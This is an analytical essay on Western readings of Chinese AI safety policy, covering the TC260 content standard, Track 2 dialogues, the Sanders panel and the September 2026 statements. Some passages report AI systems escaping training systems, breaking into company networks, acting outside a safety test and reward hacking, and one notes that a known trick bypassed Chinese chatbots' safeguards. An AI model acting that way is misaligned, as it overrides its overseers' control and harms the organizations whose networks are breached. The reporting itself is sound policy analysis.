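Eight of the 31 risks are political, and they have more weight than their number suggests. Each political risk needs at least 50 test questions, as does each kind of discrimination, while each of the other risks needs only 20. Companies must also keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden or suspicious keywords, including at least 200 for each political risk, and update it weekly. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

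The standard requires a second bank of at least 500 questions that the model must answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics. It has to train the model to discuss these subjects acceptably, which takes more work than training it to refuse.

But many of the risks, including some in the first category, would be familiar to a Western company. The translators' introduction to an earlier draft, published by CSET as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, describes some of the risks as widely recognized abroad and others as specific to the tightly censored Chinese internet.

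For AI safety readers, the most important fact about the list is that none of its 31 risks is about losing control of an AI system or about help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Colville didn't use this fact, but it is stronger evidence for his view than the position of socialist values at the top of the list. Some descriptions of Chinese policy would lead readers to expect the list to include such risks. For example, Cognitive Revolution introduced its interview with Brian Tse by referring to national AI safety standards that "explicitly address catastrophic risks including loss of control". That description fits the nonbinding TC260 framework and the committee's plans for future standards much better than it fits the list that companies must use to test a chatbot.

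English readers have had trouble checking such claims. CSET had translated a draft of the standard, but its translation of the final text is dated May 2026, ten months after Colville's article. CSET translates *anquan* as "safety" in most places, reasoning that the Chinese drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems. The drafters' own English title uses "security", which seems more accurate for a list that begins with incitement to subvert state power. CSET also doubted that regulators could enforce the strictest requirements when Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

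### Whether political control rules out concern about frontier risk

In China, political control of AI evidently exists alongside concern about frontier risk. A government may want its chatbots to repeat the party's line on Taiwan and also fear that a future system will escape human control. The party's insistence on control gives it an obvious reason to worry about such a system.

The overlap between the pledge and the standard is weaker evidence than Colville thought. The translated standard lists 41 drafting organizations, including a police research institute, several universities, a phone maker and most of the country's leading AI developers. A group this broad would almost inevitably overlap heavily with any other list of Chinese AI companies. Companies also have a commercial reason to help write the tests their products must pass, whatever they think about other risks.

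The same list can also support the convergence claim, because the people who write rules on content are often the ones who discuss frontier risk with foreigners. Tsinghua University, Peking University and the automation institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences all helped draft the standard and, according to Concordia AI, were founding members of the China AI Safety and Development Association. One of the individual drafters was Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who discussed AI with Sheehan on a panel in Shanghai in 2024.

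The standard is also poor evidence of whether the Chinese government worries about frontier risk. It applies mainly to services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, so it was bound to focus on what chatbots say. TC260, the committee behind the standard, published a separate plan in January 2025 that proposed new standards on loss of control and alignment, including a guide to building guardrails for AI.

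Sheehan had drawn this distinction in an interview with Colville (2024), *How China Thinks About AI Safety*. He said that when the party used to talk about AI safety, it mostly meant ideology, political stability and acceptable content. In the previous year or so, some official documents had begun to use the term for large-scale dangers, much as they would for industrial accidents. He thought this created an "emerging area" in which Chinese and Western scientists might be talking about the same thing. But entrepreneurs had told him that the CAC was still constantly testing their models and changing what content counted as unacceptable from week to week. He also said that "we don't really know" how well the top leaders understood AI.

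Colville is right about priorities. A Chinese company can't legally launch its chatbot if it neglects the political questions, but neglecting loss of control breaks a voluntary promise at most. Concordia couldn't tell whether anyone was writing the guardrails guide TC260 had proposed. Companies have limited time and staff, and they will spend them on the tests that decide whether they can do business. Beijing may sincerely worry about frontier risk, but by 2025 it had put far more legal force behind political control.

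Colville made another argument that doesn't depend on priorities. Some people in AI safety count authoritarian governments' use of AI to manipulate information and public opinion as a catastrophic risk in itself. On that view, the better Chinese companies become at meeting the standard, the more dangerous the result. This is a serious reason not to let Beijing define safe AI for everyone else, but it doesn't justify refusing to discuss runaway AI with Chinese scientists, and Colville didn't claim it did.

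Colville's practical disagreement with the Carnegie researchers was therefore fairly small. Singer and Sheehan had published a paper on July 17, 2025, before his article appeared, that treated control and growth as the two forces behind Chinese AI policy. Neither had claimed that Beijing had stopped caring about political control. Readers who knew their work only through Singer's phrase about consensus, or China only through Clark's title, would have needed Colville's correction much more than the researchers did.

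### How serious China's safety institutions are

That October, three Western specialists, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), published *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* in AI Frontiers, which fell between the two positions. They focused on whether Chinese experts can have any influence rather than on what they say, using the China AI Safety and Development Association as their case. AI Frontiers summarized their answer in the subtitle, saying that the new body brings together leading experts but faces obstacles to turning ambition into influence.

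The same three had explained some of those obstacles in June, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They wrote that the motivation to deal with catastrophic risks "might be limited" in China, as elsewhere, and that leaders' immediate priority was to use AI for economic growth. The association could therefore find it hard to satisfy both its government and its foreign partners, who want cooperation on safety. American politics added to the difficulty, because the Trump administration had rebranded the US AI safety institute and preferred to talk about opportunity. Hawkish attitudes were also common in both countries.

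Singer was an author of both pieces. In January 2025 he pointed to a surprising consensus among companies, and by June he was warning that China's motivation might be weak. The two statements are compatible, because companies can copy a set of promises without much government pressure to keep them. But they leave readers with quite different impressions, and Colville answered the first.

### The *Nature* article and the second round

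In late 2025 the journal *Nature* published "China is leading the world in AI governance: other countries must engage". According to Colville's reply for the China Media Project, the article argued that China's commitment to regulation made it well suited to lead on international AI governance. It urged other governments to "get on board" with the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing had proposed that July.

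This claim went further than Singer's or Clark's. They had written about shared concerns, while the *Nature* article called on countries to join an institution that China would host and presumably influence. Colville therefore shifted his attack from censorship to results, starting with misuse. He and his colleagues found that a simple, well-known trick could still bypass leading Chinese chatbots' safeguards against dangerous requests. He asked why a country so devoted to AI regulation lagged on such a basic matter behind the United States, which had hardly any.

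The standard from his first article may partly explain the American lead. It sets quotas of test questions for subversion, separatism and discrimination but has no separate category for weapons, so a company can prepare thoroughly for the official tests and remain weak on the dangers that Western safety researchers test for. Other causes probably include smaller safety teams. Cognitive Revolution also found that the American lead comes mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company built its safeguards to comply with American law.

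Colville wrote that "well-connected groups like the Chinese AI safety research firm Concordia AI" had amplified China's regulations, promises and discussions. The description is reasonable, given Tse's article in *Time* and Concordia's mission. But some of the best evidence for Colville's criticism comes from Concordia's own risk monitor, in which Chinese models do badly.

The rest of Colville's reply dealt with Beijing's motives. He pointed out that the State Council's 2017 plan had named China's international standing as the main benefit of AI, ahead of security and growth. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI could have a "lead goose effect", referring to the bird that sets the course for the rest of the flock. Colville also quoted an official commentary saying that the second version of TC260's safety framework would help "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so prepare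 the way for Chinese AI to expand abroad.

Sheehan and Singer took the framework's domestic audience as a sign of real concern about risk. The commentary shows that this concern was not the only motive, but it doesn't refute their reading, since officials could still be addressing a domestic audience by telling Chinese companies that good safety practice will help them sell abroad.

Colville expected local governments to put growth first even if Beijing did care about safety. The State Council had set steep targets for AI adoption, and provinces have often ignored environmental and safety rules to meet central government targets. His example was Hello, a bike-sharing company that had entered the self-driving car business in June 2025 and planned to have 70,000 cars by 2027. One of its test cars had just run over two pedestrians in Hunan province, although China already had several standards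 for such vehicles. A single accident is weak evidence about a country's AI policy, but the history of ignored environmental rules lends some support to his general argument.

His last main example was open models, which anyone can download and alter. He wrote that Chinese companies and industry groups knew this makes misuse easier but had offered no concrete fixes, and that Xi had just promised other countries more cooperation on open-source technology. Colville thought this made a change of course impossible. That is too strong, since a government can keep promoting open models and still require tests or safeguards before their release. In November 2026, staff from Concordia and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.AI, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which has three contributors from Zhipu. At least one Chinese developer has therefore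 started to address the problem in public, though a framework isn't a working safeguard.

Colville thought China had to be included but should not lead. That December, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) made a related case on free speech grounds in *China’s AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*. They warned that China was exporting its way of governing AI, and that democracies that failed to act would let others define the future of speech. The new organization went ahead despite such warnings. Twenty-nine countries became founding signatories in July 2026, including Russia, Pakistan, Malaysia and Indonesia, according to The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive*.

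### No public replies

Colville appears to have received no public reply to his criticisms of Singer, Sheehan, Clark, Concordia and the *Nature* article. This shouldn't count against the people he criticized, because writers often ignore criticism and some may not have seen his articles. But it meant that nobody tested his weaker arguments, such as the one based on the overlap between signatories and drafters, and that none of them had to explain how much the missing red lines or the political test questions mattered to them.

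The hopeful reading still attracts safety advocates. In October 2026, MIRI updated its memo on encouraging signals from China. The memo's newer items include a speech at that year's World AI Forum in which Xi said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Those who claimed in 2025 that views were converging had no statement this direct from China's top leader. Colville's test would be whether Chinese regulators now make companies prepare for loss of control as carefully as they prepare for questions about Taiwan.

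## Interpreters as hosts: the Singapore meeting and the foreign-influence accusations of 2026

Published documents left it unclear how much Chinese officials fear losing control of AI, so some analysts also ask Chinese experts in person. The Carnegie Endowment's China researchers run Track 2 dialogues, and Concordia AI hosts forums in the field it reports on. In the spring of 2026, a closed meeting in Singapore and a public one at the Capitol made such contact a political issue in Washington.

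### What analysts gain from dialogues

Nothing said at a Track 2 meeting binds a government. IAPS, an American AI policy think tank, distinguishes these meetings from "track 1.5" dialogues, which are also unofficial but include some government officials. It argues for concentrating on the United States and China because both are among the leaders in AI and their relations are so strained that sharing any information may take extra effort.

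Analysts who attend a meeting can ask follow-up questions, which they can't do with a translated document. Sheehan hopes to use such questions to tell real understanding from mere assurances. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. Sheehan would leave the sensitive subjects to that dialogue and use Track 2 meetings for the rest.

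Governments can also use these meetings to try out a subject before they discuss it officially. The Brookings Institution and a center at Tsinghua University have convened experts on AI and national security since 2019, and Tech Policy Press credits them with helping to prepare the official talks in Geneva in May 2024. Those talks stalled, and *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) says the Chinese delegates wanted the United States to lift export controls.

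The Brookings group may have had more influence since. In 2026 Brookings published a report from the unofficial talks on AI risks from terrorists and other non-state actors. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, later quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the new official talks would aim to keep powerful models away from such groups. The arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model had already made that worry pressing, so the Brookings work may not have been the reason for this aim.

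### What participants can't repeat

Hosts stay silent to keep this access. Track 2 meetings usually run under rules that forbid participants from revealing who said what, and a host who published an embarrassing remark would probably lose the guest who made it, and perhaps the guest's institution too. Hosts also need the goodwill of the American companies that attend.

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in several of these exchanges, shows how much about them can still become public. It reports that Chinese policymakers and industry people mostly raised practical matters such as chip restrictions, filing models with regulators, and copyright. Some Chinese experts asked why the United States kept trying to lead the conversation on safety when it had no basic federal AI law. The Americans cited California's frontier model law and existing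 consumer protection rules, and talked about models that deceive people or escape control. Some suggested that both countries should eventually build a shutdown switch into their most advanced systems. The article also reports a Chinese worry that joint testing could become a way to spy on Chinese developers.

The account is informative but anonymized, so a reader can't tell whether an objection came from someone who drafts regulations or from a professor with no influence.

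Singer's article from the same month has a related problem. He wrote that concern about extreme risks was "no longer one-sided", which is more hopeful than what the Geopolitechs author had heard. He cited only public evidence, namely the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk tests and a favorable comparison by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. He may have heard better evidence in private, but his readers can't weigh it.

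### The meeting in Singapore

In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment hosted a closed Track 2 meeting in Singapore, and Anthropic sent representatives. The company was then refusing to release its Mythos model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*, only 40 American and British institutions had access.

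At the meeting, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused. *The New York Times* reported the exchange in May, the week of Trump's trip to Beijing. Accounts based on the *Times* story differ in tone. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* says the representative cornered Anthropic's people and pushed for access, while The European Conservative says only that the representative approached the company and was immediately turned down. Both report that the exchange alarmed National Security Council officials.

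Beijing's role in the request is an inference. American officials told the *Times* that Beijing had almost certainly approved it, but neither account mentions a document or a Chinese source that confirms this. The officials may have had intelligence they could not share. Their view is also plausible because Chinese think tanks work closely with the state, and a delegate would take a risk by improvising on such a sensitive subject. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* relays a report that officials in Beijing feared the model as an offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic denied it to China for normal purposes.

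That report shows that the request matched what officials wanted, but not that they approved it beforehand. A Chinese expert could easily have asked without instruction, since Chinese banks and power companies also run software with undiscovered flaws. Even if Beijing did approve the request, the idea could have come from the think tank.

To engagement skeptics, the incident shows what can go wrong at such meetings. Carnegie invited people to discuss safety, and one of them used the meeting to ask an American company for a powerful cyber tool. The request fails Sheehan's test that an exchange should add much more safety than capability. Access to Mythos would have transferred the capability itself, though it would also have helped Chinese defenders find and fix flaws.

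Supporters of engagement can answer that Anthropic gave nothing away and Washington learned something, since the request would help an American official understand what worries Beijing. But the episode may make the next meeting less frank, because Chinese guests now know that a remark at a closed session can reach the White House and then a newspaper.

Carnegie's researchers kept defending dialogue in public. Singer's article came out in the same week as the *Times* story and called for official talks on testing models, with limits on what each side would reveal. He wanted the government to work closely with AI developers so that its negotiators didn't give away secrets by accident. Sheehan's article followed in July. Both articles make a general argument for talking to China, but neither mentions the Singapore meeting, the most newsworthy recent example of what can happen when people do.

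### Two Chinese experts at the Capitol

On the evening of April 29, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public discussion of AI's threat to human survival. The speakers were Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and, joining from China, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), the panel lasted about 75 minutes and streamed live.

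Before the event, Bessent complained that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported Sanders's answer that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down together. After the event, a *Washington Post* editorial called his hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

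Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes the full transcript, which lets readers check what the two men said. Zeng argued that the world isn't ready for superintelligence and that nobody has scientific evidence of a way to keep it safe. He also disagreed with Krueger's gloomy forecast, saying that a future system might be "super altruistic" if people became kinder. Xue called the idea of a US-Chinese AI race inaccurate and proposed "safe zones", such as safety standards, where the two countries could work together. He also said China's rules still had weaknesses.

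Critics had reason to be suspicious. American companies lead in AI, so they would lose the most from a halt to superintelligence, and a country that is behind benefits if its rival stops treating AI as a race. Xue also left censorship out of his description of Chinese regulation. He cited the rules on generative AI without mentioning that they require socialist values, and nobody on the panel asked about it. One reader of Pekingnology's transcript regretted that the speakers had not discussed how a political elite might use AI to hold power permanently. A specialist on Chinese AI rules would have been a useful fifth speaker.

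Xue's institute, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, later made the event sound more harmonious than it was. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) described a joint warning and "a rare alignment", and left out Zeng's disagreement with Krueger. It also credited Xue with proposing shared systems for monitoring risk, a proposal that doesn't appear in the transcript.

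### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report

On May 18, three days after Trump left Beijing, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) called the panel the "culmination of an influence campaign". Its author, Sam Lyman, described three sources of foreign influence on American opposition to data centers: Chinese and Russian state media, nonprofits funded by the Shanghai-based American businessman Neville Roy Singham, and foundations set up by European billionaires. Sanders was central to Lyman's account because he had introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centers a month before the panel.

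Lyman documented ties between the two Chinese speakers and the state. Xue chairs the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance and is a counsellor of the State Council. Sanders had introduced him as the committee's chairman and a senior fellow at Brookings, but did not mention that he was a counsellor. The counsellor's post (参事) is advisory, and English readers can easily confuse it with state councilor (国务委员), one of the highest offices in the government. China Daily and Global Times had featured Xue at least six times in two years. Zeng had written an article for China Daily in 2022 that used one of Xi's foreign policy slogans, and Global Times had published three of his opinion pieces since 2023.

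These facts are worth knowing, and they make it unlikely that either man would criticize Beijing before an American audience. They don't show that anyone in Beijing sent them or told them what to say. Lyman also made several claims about the speakers that don't hold up:

| Claim in the report | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Xue repeated his opposition to export controls on the panel. | In the transcript, neither Chinese speaker mentions export controls, chips or data centers. |
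| Xue had stated that position on Chinese state television two months earlier. | The interview aired in February 2025, 14 months before the panel. |
| Xue called the controls "counterproductive". | The word comes from the broadcaster's summary of the interview, as Lyman's own quotation shows. |
| Both speakers are "officials tied to the Chinese government". | Xue is a professor and Zeng heads a research institute. Both also advise the government. |

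The rest of the report is uneven. Lyman had good evidence that Chinese state outlets ran stories blaming data centers for high electricity bills, and that Singham funds groups that share Beijing's positions. He was less convincing when he treated the 107 days between a public letter from more than 230 organizations and Sanders's bill as a sign of coordination, since groups publish demands so that legislators will adopt them. Lyman left it to investigators to determine whether the three sources formally coordinate, and acknowledged that nobody in Singham's network has been charged under the law on foreign agents.

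Some who passed the report on were less careful. The Washington Examiner's *Foreign influence operations are fueling the anti-data center movement* (2026) said the report had revealed coordination "behind the scenes". *How China Hijacked Bernie & AOC's War on AI* (2026), an episode of the institute's own podcast, Bitcoin Policy Hour, said two of the panelists "worked for the Chinese government". Senator Tom Cotton called for a Justice Department investigation into foreign efforts against data centers, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Notorious, China-Based American Mogul Is Running Shadowy Influence Campaign*.

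The institute has its own interests. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* describes it as a nonprofit that mainly advocates for the cryptocurrency industry, and it has argued for two years that American security depends on computing infrastructure. Lyman was chief speechwriter to Bessent, the Sanders panel's most prominent critic, and before that directed public policy at Riot Platforms, a digital asset and AI infrastructure company. The institute discloses both jobs in his biography. These ties are a reason to check his claims, though some of what he wrote about Xue is wrong regardless of them.

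Opponents of data centers rejected the wider accusation. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) quotes Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA as saying that corporations point to "outside agitators" whenever they want to dodge legitimate criticism. In *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, the researcher Sadek says that Americans lead the online conversation against data centers.

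### The covert accounts

Three weeks after Lyman's report, OpenAI published evidence of an actual covert operation. It said in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group produced comments and comic strips claiming that data centers raised families' electricity bills. The other produced cartoons against American tariffs, with instructions to show Trump and leave out Xi.

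Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* adds that OpenAI linked the data center group to a Chinese government contractor but could not directly attribute the tariff group. Accounts that were probably fake posted the comics on X beside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI found no sign that the material spread beyond the operation's own activity, and its investigator Ben Nimmo said the debate already existed.

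OpenAI also has a stake, because it needs data centers and the second campaign probably targeted the company itself. But it could see what the users typed into ChatGPT, which is much better evidence of intent than a list of newspaper appearances.

Hidden accounts and named speakers call for different responses. An American who saw the comics on X could not know that a Chinese contractor might be behind them. Viewers of the Sanders panel knew the speakers' names, countries and government committee, and could discount what they heard. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, nevertheless argued that the covert operation made Sanders's conduct look "even more reprehensible". OpenAI's findings have no bearing on the panel. The accounts complained about electricity bills and tariffs, while Xue and Zeng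 talked about losing control of AI, and OpenAI reported no connection between the accounts and the two speakers.

### Who stood accused

Neither Lyman's account of the three sources of influence nor OpenAI's statement mentions Carnegie, Concordia AI, CSET, DigiChina, ChinAI or anyone who works for them. In the Singapore case, the American officials suspected Beijing, not the hosts. The closest link to the Sanders panel was Helen Toner, CSET's director. In his opening speech, Sanders quoted her recent remarks in the Senate about AI companies.

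Lyman's reasoning could still apply to the interpreters, because they depend on people like Xue and Zeng. Both men advise the government, appear in state media and work with foreign scientists, as do many of the Chinese experts worth hearing. If sharing a platform with them counted as taking part in a Chinese influence campaign, most Track 2 dialogues would count too.

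## September 2026: several readings of the same Chinese signals

Chinese officials made four statements about AI risk between September 13 and 24, 2026, and interpreters drew quite different conclusions from them. The minister of state security published an essay on the dangers of AI. The standards committee TC260 released a new version of its safety framework. The foreign ministry rejected American calls to slow AI development, and Xi Jinping said on a visit to Washington that people must keep AI under control.

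The statements followed an alarming summer, which the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* recounts. In July, a group of OpenAI's models escaped from the company's training systems, then broke into the networks of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models. Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organizations that month. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of a safety test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would require China's cooperation.

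### The four statements

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, which spies abroad and deals with political threats at home. His signed essay appeared in *Cybersecurity Magazine*, a journal affiliated with the CAC, and Sinocism hosts an English translation. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Chen named six kinds of risk, including one to the security of China's political regime.

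According to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Chen put that risk first. He wrote that hostile forces could use fake video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare", and that one convincing fabrication about a senior leader might set off unrest. He also warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical information infrastructure. He wanted stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more homegrown technology, but not slower development.

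On September 14, the authorities released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework at the opening of China's cybersecurity week in Jinan. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) highlighted its coverage of AI agents. Lee adds that the CAC's framework recognizes loss of control and biological risks. The 2024 version already contained warnings about runaway AI and AI that helps non-experts make biological weapons, so version 3.0 shows that the regulator still takes these risks seriously, not that its views have changed.

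The same day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) calls the response a sharp rebuke. The ministry dismissed the proposal as "fearmongering", and Chinese state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes, so the ministry had a reason to reject his essay regardless of its views on the pace of AI.

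The Washington summit came ten days later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng on September 20 and proposed that the two countries notify each other about AI safety matters, according to The News International's *US-China AI talks* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carried the state news agency Xinhua's description of "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges within wider trade talks. At the summit Xi called for joint action against the misuse of AI and said that AI "must be kept under human control", much as he had in Shanghai in July.

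The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither government agreed to slow anything down. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China felt the same. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted Xi, who urged safeguards, with Trump, who resisted curbs. That contrast is accurate, but Xi had not offered to restrain Chinese developers, and a reader could easily conclude that he had.

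### Concordia AI: the regulator and the talks

Concordia AI gave the most prominence to the regulator and the diplomacy. Brief #28 of its newsletter, dated September 10, was headlined "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". Brief #29, published the day before Xi met Trump, was billed as an explanation of what the new framework "tells us" ahead of that meeting. Brief #30, in mid-October, was about what would come next in the talks.

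Brief #28 appeared four days before version 3.0, so the warnings in its headline must have come from an earlier statement, probably by the regulator and perhaps in a preview of the framework. Lee credits the warnings to the framework but links to a Chinese news report dated September 1.

These headlines make sense because Concordia's readers want to know whether Chinese regulators worry about the same catastrophes they do. Sheehan and Singer argued in 2025 that the framework's second version was good evidence of official concern because the CAC released it in China, for a domestic audience. But by the same reasoning, a framework launched in Jinan is a poor guide to what Xi would accept at the summit in Washington.

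The headlines and subtitles of briefs #29 and #30 don't mention Chen's essay, although Chen, as minister of state security, outranks a standards committee. Someone who skimmed the headlines would learn of the Chinese regulator's concern about runaway AI, but not of the intelligence chief's concern about fake videos of the country's leaders. Concordia's focus on extreme risk could explain the choice, as could the awkwardness, for an organization in Beijing, of drawing foreigners' attention to regime security.

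The smaller items in the briefs help show what developers are doing, which readers can't learn from official documents. Concordia reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model and a new safety department at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. It also covered DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a way to score well without doing the task properly.

### Lee: control against speed

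Channing Lee is director for global partnerships at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington group that Eric Schmidt founded to help the United States compete in technology. She starts from the apparent paradox that an American president had sided with Beijing against restraint, yet the two governments had agreed to manage AI risks together.

She answers that the two countries are having different debates. Americans argue about safety and speed, meaning how fast models should improve compared with people's ability to test and secure them. In China, she writes, the main tension is between speed and the party's control of information, data and social order. Speed there includes how quickly the whole economy adopts AI as well as how quickly the models improve.

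Lee then assigns parts of the bureaucracy to the two sides:

- **Control:** the Ministry of State Security, and the CAC with its content rules and security assessments.
- **Speed:** the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which is the state planning agency, and the industry ministry. Both are central to the AI Plus plan and its adoption targets. Local officials, who want to show off computing centers, push the same way.

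A smaller community works on frontier risk. It includes the Shanghai AI Laboratory and, to some extent, the science ministry, which helped issue trial rules on ethics reviews. Lee thinks this community has far less institutional power than the other two.

Lee's main evidence is Chen's essay, which is a good guide to what the security services care about. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the government, since the head of an agency that protects the regime is likely to put the regime first. Lee's division also fits the CAC poorly, as she partly acknowledges. The CAC belongs to the control side, but it supervises the committee that wrote the framework's passages on loss of control, so it evidently both polices political content and considers runaway AI.

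She is more persuasive about companies. Like Alex Colville, she thinks Chinese developers worry more about the rules on political content than about distant dangers. She accepts that the companies' safety work is real, and cites a report that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks but keeps the results private.

Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control". The question is fair because a party that tolerates no rivals could mean control over a runaway machine or over citizens with powerful chatbots. In some official texts, the context shows that the concern is a runaway machine. The frameworks of 2024 and 2025 describe an AI that seeks power for itself.

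### Reuters, *The New York Times* and one headline with two meanings

Reuters emphasized nearly the opposite. Its report, published in The Straits Times as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), found that the Chinese authorities consider an escape from human oversight "serious enough to plan for". It traced the idea from the 2024 framework to the 2025 version, then to an expert commentary on the CAC's website about threats to human survival and "AI breaking loose", and finally to Xi's speech in July.

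Reuters also found signs that regulators were turning the principle into more specific rules. In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior. The guidelines also call for users to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions, and they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. That phrase probably covers ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting its user's files, as well as catastrophic ones, so it is weaker evidence of fear about extinction than it first appears.

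The report used Chen's essay only for his warning about American models. It omitted the political risks he raised, Guo's rebuke and version 3.0 of the framework, which came out that same day. Its individual facts may be right, but it makes Beijing seem closer to Western safety researchers than the full record supports.

A day later, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) carried the same headline, but according to its summary, Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology". Both descriptions can be true, since governments also plan for accidents at nuclear power stations they consider safe.

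Lily Kuo of *The New York Times* went further, writing that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up whoever was responsible. Singapore's *The Straits Times* also ran her article, as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), with an AI-generated summary at the top. The summary described China as relying on strict government control "rather than fearing loss of control over technology", and contrasted a Chinese view of AI as part of nature with the West's apocalyptic one.

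Confidence in the state's power could well explain why officials who plan for loss of control see no need to slow down. But a blackout within China would do little against the kind of AI system described in the CAC's own frameworks, which acquires outside resources and copies itself. The cultural explanation is hard to test and fits badly with Chinese scientists' public warnings of human extinction.

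### Carnegie, ChinaTalk and the case for a domestic motive

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026), an American journalist, asked a dozen specialists seven questions. Thompson had kept hearing that America can't slow down because China won't, often from people who first said they weren't China experts.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told him that Xi sees AI as a tool for a huge range of industries, and pointed to the AI Plus plan. Sheehan said Americans fit every safety incident and solved mathematics problem into a story about whether AGI is close, while China's leaders judge new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". His disagreement with Lee matters for policy. If Sheehan is right that the leaders haven't made up their minds, worse incidents or better arguments could sway them, whereas evidence about runaway models will probably matter less if, as Lee believes, their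 priorities follow from the party's need for control.

Sheehan accepted that the American labs are in a prisoner's dilemma with China, in which each side races because it expects the other to, though both might be better off if neither did. He doubted that superintelligence would give one country a "decisive strategic advantage", and said that nuclear security specialists find that hard to believe.

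In the same article, the economist Martin Chorzempa called himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as a goal, and other labs have talked to investors about AI that improves itself. He said the companies see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American work on alignment and security. That plan is worrying because, if they catch up, they would no longer have a leader's work to borrow.

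ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translated parts of a viral blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that runs models efficiently on chips. Liu expects AI to match his work within about a year. He carries on because other companies would build such systems anyway and end his career "in the exact same manner". He wants the best AI to be open and cheap, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. The post's popularity suggests that distrust of Amodei's proposal extended beyond the foreign ministry, though one engineer's post can't represent Chinese opinion.

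Two other writers offered a way to reconcile the new framework with the rebuke. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026), published two weeks before Chen's essay, argues that Chinese policymakers must come to see AI safety as their own priority rather than a foreign demand. It compares AI safety to climate change, which Chan thinks Beijing began to take seriously in the late 2000s. Lim similarly thinks Beijing wants an equal say when countries set AI standards. If they are right, officials can warn about runaway AI and still reject an American company's plan for dealing with it.

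One weakness of the climate comparison is that China could cut emissions by building industries in which it now leads the world, whereas slowing AI would create no obvious new industry.

### Disagreements of fact and of emphasis

| Reading | What it puts first | What it leaves out or plays down |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI, briefs #28 to #30 | The regulator's warnings and Framework 3.0 | Chen's essay, absent from the headlines and subtitles |
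| Lee | Chen's essay, especially political security | The framework's warnings, which she mentions briefly |
| Reuters | Chen's warning about American models, then the older frameworks | Framework 3.0, Chen's political risks and the foreign ministry's rebuke |
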